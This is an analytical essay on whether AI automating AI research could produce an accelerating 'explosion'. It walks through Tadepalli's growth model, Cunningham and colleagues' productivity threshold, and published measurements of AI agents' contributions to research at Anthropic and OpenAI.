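| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour raises output by about a third. When AI labour is 10 times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same computers have to cover more work. The largest gains come from increasing both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do.

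Chan and colleagues estimated that AI running on one company's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, thousands of times as many as it employs. But if the AI could do only half the tasks in research, it would multiply research output by less than six. The pace of discovery would rise by even less, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

### Why an explosion needs both kinds of progress

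An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating while the number of people and chips stays fixed. Tadepalli replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation with research output, R, so technology's percentage growth rate is δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

Here A is the level of AI technology. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The argument then runs as follows:

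1. The growth rate rises only if R^λ grows faster than A^β.
2. Research output can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X. Once AI does most of the work, this total grows in proportion to A^η. Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if λη is greater than β.
3. Research output can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks either. The ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), so λμ must also be greater than (1 − σ)β.
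4. In the long run, output follows whichever limit grows more slowly, so an explosion requires both conditions.

Growth in Tadepalli's model is singular if both the efficiency condition and the capability condition hold. When η is 1, the efficiency condition becomes λ > β, which is the condition for a labour explosion. Tadepalli's model adds the capability condition.

If efficiency alone improves fast enough, AI does the tasks it already handles ever more cheaply, while people slow down the remaining tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noted that activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of costs as others become cheaper.

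If capability improves fast enough and efficiency does not, AI can do more and more tasks, but the company has too little AI labour to do them all well. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers. Without these gains, a nearly fixed AI workforce faces ever harder problems, as a stable human population does.

In this model, an explosion is possible even though AI never automates every task, as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough. Each doubling of total research to date has to cut that share by at least 24% if σ is 0.61, and by half if σ is zero.

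### Estimates from recent progress

To find out whether AI meets these conditions, Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both have to be above 1. The calculation uses six inputs, with growth rates converted here into yearly multiples:

| Input | Central value | Range |
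|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth in the length of task AI can complete | 6.9 times a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of that growth due to better software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| *k*, how quickly longer tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, how far tasks can replace one another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

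Efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research staff, so the efficiency return is 1.07. Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the required minimum of 2.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In the model, AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If long tasks become rarer at the estimated rate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing growth from bigger training runs, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45, so each doubling of research raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

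Both central estimates are therefore above 1, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| AI meets both conditions | 49% |
| AI meets only the capability condition | 37% |
| AI meets only the efficiency condition | 7% |
| AI meets neither | 7% |

The 49% depends on the model being right and on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The comparison between the two returns is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so a shortage of AI labour looks more likely to prevent an explosion than a shortage of ability. The fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced no explosions, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one.

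### The weakest assumptions

The efficiency estimate combines four measurements that give very different results. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The rest is split equally between the computing needed to train language models, the computing needed to train image classifiers, and the part of the gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues that works equally well at any scale. The price data alone would give a return of 1.36, while the last measurement alone would give about 0.1, the lowest of the four. Leaving it out would raise the combined return to about 1.26.

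The choice of research input matters as much. Tadepalli counts staff but leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be the most serious bottleneck. Including it would raise the yearly growth in inputs to about 3.2 times and lower the efficiency return to 0.8. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and the price data running from April 2024 to November 2025.

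The capability estimate has more room for error, but it extrapolates a long way. Tadepalli had measured human times for 96 tasks. Only 15 took longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5, while an AI research project can take months. Fitting the pattern to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, lowers *k* to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, and setting it to zero while keeping the original *k* lowers the return by about as much. Making both changes lowers the return to about 0.5.

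METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Of the 16 features METR uses to rate how messy a task is, such as needing a lot of outside context, the average task has about three. A system could become reliable at long, well-defined tasks and still struggle to decide what a project should be about. Ord has similar doubts about what time horizons measure.

Tadepalli's most important assumption for this dispute is that when an AI gets better at a task it can already do, the improvement counts as efficiency. A brilliant answer is therefore worth some number of adequate ones. The Radford problem then returns on a smaller scale, because if choosing a research direction is one task, enough mediocre choices can still replace an excellent one. Tadepalli accepts this, but considers it more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is probably reasonable for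 writing test code, where several adequate attempts may do as well as one very good one. It is doubtful for choosing a research direction, because someone has to recognise the excellent choice among the others.

### Human abilities or superhuman ones

If tasks depend on one another as Tadepalli assumes, the new-minds view is right that speed and numbers can't fully replace ability. But the abilities missing in the model are ones that people already have. An AI that could do every research task as well as a competent person would have a capability of 100% and still be only human-level. The model is therefore evidence against an explosion from fast AI with large gaps in its abilities, but not against one from many fast, human-level minds that are good at the whole job.

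The estimates count somewhat against the new-minds view, because they suggest that AI is acquiring human abilities quickly enough and may run short of labour instead. A defender could answer that the model leaves out the main advantage of a better mind. If a system had good enough judgement to avoid 99 of every 100 failed experiments, Tadepalli would record a jump in efficiency, but past trends in the price of AI could not have predicted it. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model does not cover an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

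Such judgement would help most where the estimated return is closest to 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If ordinary efficiency gains are slightly too slow to reach that threshold, better-than-human researchers might make up the difference, and an explosion would then require new kinds of minds. It would not require them if the true return is comfortably above 1.

### How much research each gain in capability produces

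Cunningham and colleagues set their 15% threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they don't have to list research tasks. The index is a single overall score, and a gain of one point can reflect a new ability or an improvement in an existing one. "Capability" therefore has a broader meaning here than in Tadepalli's model.

They derive the 15% in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
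2. Across past models, multiplying computing power by about 2.7 raised the index by roughly 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, one point requires about 15% more efficient algorithms.
3. One point therefore takes about 15% more research effort. If an AI that is one point better supplies more than that, it pays for the next point and leaves something over, so progress speeds up.

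Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The 9% estimate of how much each point has raised productivity in practice is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

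Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is also sceptical. Its author guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. If five is closer to the truth, a genuine fourfold gain would have nearly doubled the pace of progress.

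The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and it probably understates what the latest improvements are worth, because the gain per point has been rising. If, hypothetically, the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. Both this calculation and Tadepalli's therefore depend heavily on how fast AI efficiency is improving.

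The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been so far, while Tadepalli calculates what would happen in the long run if recent rates of improvement continued and people did an ever smaller share of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could stop soon after it starts. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. A company might then see a burst of rapid progress and mistake it for the beginning of an explosion. The researchers expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

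### How much research AI leads at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. Claude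 at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

If AI could do only that 26% of the work, a large share, the rest would still limit research output. By Tadepalli's ceiling, unlimited copies would raise output to at most 2.2 times its former level with σ at 0.61, or 1.35 times with σ at zero. This calculation ignores that Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

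The same figures provide a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return. If all work that Claude doesn't lead counts as human-only, the human-only share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. With Tadepalli's other central values, and 46% of the change credited to software, this gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which would be too low for an explosion. The check covers only six months at one company and relies on Claude's ratings of its own role. Staff may also be slow to hand over work that Claude could already do, in which case the true return is higher. Still, the result suggests that the capability condition is less certain to be met than the estimate from time horizons implies.

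METR, an outside evaluator, measured the effect on progress more directly by examining internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP 2026). According to Globaia, the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October. Most of this came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

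Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely.

If METR is right, people with AI assistants have already roughly doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. That would support the human-thought view's claim that better tools can accelerate research before anyone builds a mind more capable than a human's. The pace may not keep doubling, though, because each further speed-up leaves human work as a larger share of what remains.

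### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a researcher's, the combined labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. In Tadepalli's model, research output could then rise to at most 4.1 times its original level, even if the agents could do every task. Companies would need far more efficient agents, or far more computers, to reach the right-hand side of the table above.

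OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, estimated how often agents succeeded. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Task lengths are the time a person would probably need.

| Research task | Success in March 2026 | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours, without human help | 23% | 46% |
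| Tasks of four to eight hours, without human help | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | not given | 25% |

The rates for longer tasks rose quickly, which supports Tadepalli's expectation that AI will take over longer and longer work. The gap between types of task supports the idea that some jobs will delay the others. Agents did worst at writing the code that runs trained models. Improving this code is one way to make AI labour cheaper, and Tadepalli thinks progress on cost is the most likely to fall short. However, new training methods and smaller models can also make AI cheaper to run.

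Running more agents can partly make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, five agents working separately would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. At 25%, ten agents would reach about 94%. But this works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and if the agents fail for different reasons. A 46% average could also mean that agents always complete 46% of the tasks and never the rest, in which case extra attempts wouldn't help. OpenAI could show which is closer to the truth by giving the same task to many agents and publishing how often at least one succeeds.

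Agents also had human help with many of their longer tasks. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. When people have to step in that often, their time limits how many agents a company can usefully run, however cheap each agent becomes.

Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, much as in the Baumol effect.

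AI may be acquiring some of this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. The test involved choosing the next step in research already under way, which is a smaller decision than choosing what to research.
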